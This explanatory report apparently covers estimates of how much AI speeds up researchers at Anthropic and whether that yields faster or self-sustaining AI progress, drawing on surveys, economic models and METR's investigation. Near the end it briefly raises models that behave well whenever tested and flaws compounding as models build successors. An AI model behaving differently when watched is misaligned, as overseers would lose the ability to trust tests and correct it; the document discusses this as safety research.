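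The poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway. Taken literally, this means uplift on old tasks, so by the inequality value uplift would be at least 4. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, in which case 4 is closer to an upper limit. Anthropic said in June that true uplift in March was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

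Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the number meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates three things that a person might report under the name of uplift:

- **Current work acceleration** is how much slower last week's work would have been without AI. This is METR's uplift on new tasks.
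- **Serial labor acceleration** is how many times faster everyone would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, for the company to do as well without AI. This is close to value uplift.
- **Parallel labor acceleration** is how many times more employees the company would need to do as well without AI. It resembles METR's question about copies.

Redwood guessed that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was about 1.55, but called the estimate low in confidence and precision. It thought that informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Redwood based its guess on judgment, not new data, but the figure falls within the range of METR's value answers.

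In a smaller survey on the same model, one of 18 Anthropic employees thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that even these estimates would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with its previous model.

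Both critics want better surveys inside AI companies, but they would ask different people. METR would ask managers and the staff who study productivity, because they already have to judge whether the spending on AI is worth it. Redwood would rather survey a few employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means than an unbiased sample of employees who don't. Managers can compare the output of whole teams, though some will have approved the spending they are judging. Employees who follow AI forecasting closely may already have strong opinions about how fast the technology is moving.

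## From individual uplift to the pace of AI research, 2026

Even a perfect survey of researchers at an AI company would not show how much faster the company's research was moving, because faster coding speeds up research only if it makes researchers more productive overall and they have enough computing power to test their additional ideas. In July, METR (2026) called the claims that AI is already speeding up algorithmic progress credible, but said the size of the effect is hard to tell. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power.

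| Link in the chain | What can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Faster coding raises researcher uplift | Researchers do much more than code, and some of the extra code is worth little |
| Researcher uplift speeds up research | Experiments need computing power, and ideas get harder to find |
| Faster research brings better models sooner | Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, and some abilities may not improve with the methods |

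### Eight times as much merged code

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The figure had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It reached 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

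Anthropic said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. "Typical" is also a loose description, since Kwa points out that the figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, which doesn't show the median engineer's output. A few people who run many agents at once, like the METR employee with the highest time-savings factor, could raise the average a lot.

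### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. He divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, and combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is the value of her research, $q_n$ is the amount of code she produces, and $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, such as planning, writing and talking to colleagues. $\beta$ is the share of her time that she spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, so $q_o$ doesn't change. If her code output rises by a factor of $M$, her uplift is

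$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If she spent half her time coding, $U$ is the square root of 8, or 2.83. AI would then be as useful to Anthropic as having every researcher do everything, including meetings, 2.83 times as fast.

Kwa chose one half because it is roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The result depends heavily on this choice. By the same formula, a researcher who spent a third of her time coding would have an uplift of 2, and one who spent 70% would have an uplift of 4.3.

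Amdahl's law gives a lower estimate. If AI makes half of the work eight times as fast and the rest stays the same, the researcher is only 1.78 times as fast overall. But it assumes that research always needs the same amount of code for each hour of thought. Kwa's formula allows for researchers changing the mix, for example by testing ten versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which one to test.

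### Elasticity of substitution

How much a researcher gains from changing the mix depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, between code and other work. If a unit of code takes 1% less time relative to a unit of other work, the ratio of code to other work rises by $\sigma$ percent. The elasticity is 0 for left and right shoes, because an extra left shoe is useless by itself, and high for butter and margarine, because either will do. In the Cobb-Douglas function, the elasticity is 1, so the researcher keeps spending the same share of her time on code.

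Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general function that allows any value. Let $g$ be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most value, then

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Given $M = 8$ and a value for $\sigma$, the two equations determine $g$ and $U$. The last column of the table gives the solutions to the same equations for a rise in code output much larger than the one Anthropic reported.

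| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift with 8 times the code | Researcher uplift with 30 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 10.7 |

With eight times the code, the uplift is close to 2.8 in almost every row, because two effects nearly cancel. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for output to rise eightfold, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers would have moved most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same output.

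They cancel this well only because of the size of the increase. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that the change in the logarithm of $U$ is approximately

$$\beta(1-\beta)\left[-\ln M + \frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The bracket is zero when $\ln M = 2$, or $M \approx 7.4$, and eight is very close to that. With 30 times the code, the answer would range from 2.7 to 10.7, so the method will become less informative if code output keeps growing.

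The equations also rule out some values of the elasticity. If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportion, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their code, however fast the AI was. An elasticity of 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's staff now spend 3.5% of their time coding and do it 114 times as fast, which Kwa finds implausible. He concludes that it is at least 0.5.

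This lower limit holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Demirer and colleagues modeled how code turns into releases and found that an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and other work best fit their autocomplete data. Their model differs from Kwa's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But if code and other work are such poor substitutes, the most likely explanation for an eightfold rise in lines of code is that many of the new lines do less than the old ones.

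### What the extra lines are worth

Kwa tested one version of this problem by assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. This lowered the estimated uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the old coding time went into low-stakes work. He also lists reasons the true figure could be below 2.

Code written with AI may take more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is that they added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the company's real output rose about 4.4 times, and the estimated uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

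He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and he has heard that newer models are not much wordier than those in use then. The later rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old level should therefore be mostly real, though people who no longer have time to read the code may let it get longer.

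Some of the extra code also comes from task substitution and may contribute little to research. His model allows for the falling value of additional code, but only if researchers spend their time where it helps most. They may instead write more code because it has become fun or their employer encourages it.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at work other than coding, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate.

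Some of his METR colleagues disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible for a single researcher but thinks one metric shouldn't change anyone's mind this much. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and an uplift of about 1.6 by Kwa's formula. Anthropic could settle part of the disagreement by checking its own records for how much the new code does and how its researchers now divide their time.

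### The compute bottleneck

A researcher with a new idea for training usually has to train a model to test it. An agent can write the code for the experiment in minutes, but the training run still needs chips. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers how fast progress would be if AI supplied abundant research labor. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said his field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power.

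Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a rough formula for combining the two inputs:

$$\text{research pace} = (\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

Each input is measured as a multiple of its earlier level, so doubling both doubles the pace of research. If compute stays the same, Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.83 raises the pace to 1.77 times its earlier level. With compute still fixed, doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.52, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

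Greenblatt chose the weights by judgment. He also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as the weight on labor, and the table shows how much the choice affects the result. The last column adds his assumption that a third of all AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect.

| Weight on labor | Research pace at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double research pace | Uplift needed to double all AI progress |
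|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10.1 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The difference between the last two columns affects how much warning Anthropic would get. The company treats an AI-driven doubling in the pace of its progress as a threshold for dangerous acceleration. If that covers all progress, as its wording suggests, the researchers' uplift would have to reach about 5.3, and Kwa's 3.52 is too low. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be 40 if it meant the fourfold gain from its staff survey. Greenblatt is very skeptical that a doubling would take that much, because he expects an uplift of 40 to do much more than double the pace.

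Kwa finds even a pace of 1.77 alarming because compute is also tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that growth multiplies the input to research by about 1.6 a year, and Anthropic's threshold does not count this contribution. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, the total input would be 5.1 times as large and Anthropic would still not have crossed the threshold.

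Whether more input means faster progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so effort has to triple every year to keep progress at the same pace. On those figures, a one-time 1.77-fold increase in effort is worth about half a year of its usual growth. Progress would speed up for a while and then return to its old rate, leaving the company about six months ahead.

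### When acceleration could sustain itself

AI can cause a lasting acceleration only if the improvements it makes possible keep raising researcher uplift. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for AI that builds its successor without people.

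Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The ratio $g_A/g_R$ compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Since both triple each year, it is about 1. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, estimated at 6.5 from past models.

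The product exceeds 1 if each index point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear gain for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as those researchers reported, the average gain is 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4.

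If each index point raises research effort by 9%, the feedback loop amplifies progress but does not sustain it. One extra point eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 9% as well, which adds a little over half a point to the index. That gain adds another third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the original. At 15%, each point would add another full point, and the gains would continue indefinitely.

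Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It is also a gain in how fast people work, and total research effort rises by less than that because research also needs compute. If researchers' work has a weight of 0.55, as Greenblatt assumes, a fourfold gain comes to about 5% per index point, and Kwa's figure of 2.83 comes to less than 4%. The calculation also pairs a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

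The average could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to keep rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft.

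### Why the uplift studies don't supply the missing number

The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest of the three terms to measure. Cunningham and colleagues review uplift data from METR's survey of technical workers, Anthropic's staff poll and Anthropic's merged-code figure. They find the sizes of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. These figures all compare working with AI to working without it, but the model requires an estimate of the gain from a slightly better AI.

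A randomized trial could measure the benefit of extra capability by giving some researchers a newer model and others an older one. Nobody would have to work without AI, the requirement that drove developers away from METR's second trial. The 2025 experiment on consulting and data-analysis tasks came closest to this design, and people's assisted work in it did not improve with better models.

The paper also describes an indirect way to estimate a better model's effect on research effort from spending. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the effect equals the share of the budget spent on running AI for research, multiplied by a measure of how well quality replaces quantity in AI labor. Older work suggests this measure is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, AI companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI models to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15,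 even the whole budget would not be enough.

No company publishes the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months, but didn't give the current level. The growth is evidence that its researchers now find agents much more useful, but it also means that the share was at most 1% at the start.

### Progress that speeds up and stalls

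The condition can also hold for a time and then fail if AI helps with only some of the algorithms used to train a model. Suppose training uses equal amounts of compute on two processes and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls by 45%, and further improvement to the same process can save at most another 5% of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with redesigning the models.

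In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a short robot in an orchard. The robot quickly picks the low apples, including some that people missed, but it cannot reach the rest however long it works. Two runs of the same agent are therefore worth much less than two people. Each new AI model reaches a little higher, so progress comes in jumps, and people still have to find the deeper ideas.

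A public competition to train a small language model quickly gives this picture some support. Since May 2024, entrants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method that people developed, saved 21% of the training time in one step, while two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty examined saved about 1% each. The comparison somewhat favors Muon, which came in the competition's first months, when there was much more time left to save.

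Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the help that agents give to human researchers, which is what the uplift studies measure. In practice both happen at once, and a person's deep idea may open up new easy improvements for agents to make.

### What the laboratories reported

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described AI's acceleration of the company's overall progress as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling." It attributed the gains mostly to carrying out engineering work and less to research judgment. This doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate, since an uplift of 2.83 far less than doubles the overall pace on Greenblatt's assumptions. But Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't check the claim.

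METR had already questioned how Anthropic reached such conclusions. In May 2026, it published a review that found the case on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report inadequate (METR, 2026). METR said the staff survey behind that case provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

Tests of AI working alone give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show that models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four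 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real training speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Anthropic later let METR examine its internal data. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR's researchers studied compute records, staff surveys and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They published their report on November 5.

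The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

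The staff's own estimates were again much higher. In informal polls, people using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Greenblatt's assumptions allow a rough comparison of these numbers. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.8. That would require a researcher uplift of about 4.2, which is a third of what the staff reported but well above the 1.55 that Greenblatt guessed in April.

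METR's result is the best evidence so far that uplift at an AI company has turned into faster progress, because it is based on measurements of the models rather than researchers' beliefs about their own productivity. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the progress of late 2025.

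Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

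A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times as it received more information and isn't confident in its current view.

### Fast and slow readings

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. He notes that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 only six weeks earlier.

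Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, had been more cautious in the spring, when he judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. By November, thezvi reports, he was projecting from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that AI will take over the remaining work as easily as it took over coding.

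Many skeptics reject that assumption. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus argued in June that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control, and that human-level general intelligence will require new ideas. METR found in its report that people still direct the research and AI mostly assists them, which supports part of his argument. But the models themselves now seem to be improving faster, which goes beyond faster coding. Anthropic answers the point about new ideas by saying that breakthroughs come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

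Other doubts concern what an acceleration would produce. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes that general superintelligence would quickly follow the automation of AI research, and notes that AI companies now concentrate on coding and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than in broad ones. METR's index can't settle whether an acceleration would extend to broad abilities, because it mostly measures tasks on which both sides expect rapid progress.

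### Research judgment and safety research

Anthropic has tried to measure judgment directly. It chose 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared that step with the person's. Opus 4.5's step was judged better in 51% of comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's in 64% in April 2026.

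Anthropic had chosen those moments because the person could have done better. In 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The first result shows that models are improving and could help a researcher who is stuck, but the second suggests that a researcher who is doing well would usually do worse by following them.

The gap matters for the hope that AI will also speed up AI safety research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute.

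People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. An agent that is good at raising a score can speed up the parts of safety research that have a trustworthy score. Finding one is often the hard part, because a dangerous model might behave well whenever someone tests it.

Anthropic describes one future in which models have enough research taste, and are trustworthy enough, to find safety solutions that people have missed, and another in which small flaws grow as each model builds the next. It says this second possibility is among the things it is least certain about. If engineering keeps speeding up but judgment doesn't, developers will reach more capable models sooner without becoming correspondingly better at knowing what to test. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a sudden jump in capabilities would leave less time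 to put safeguards in place.
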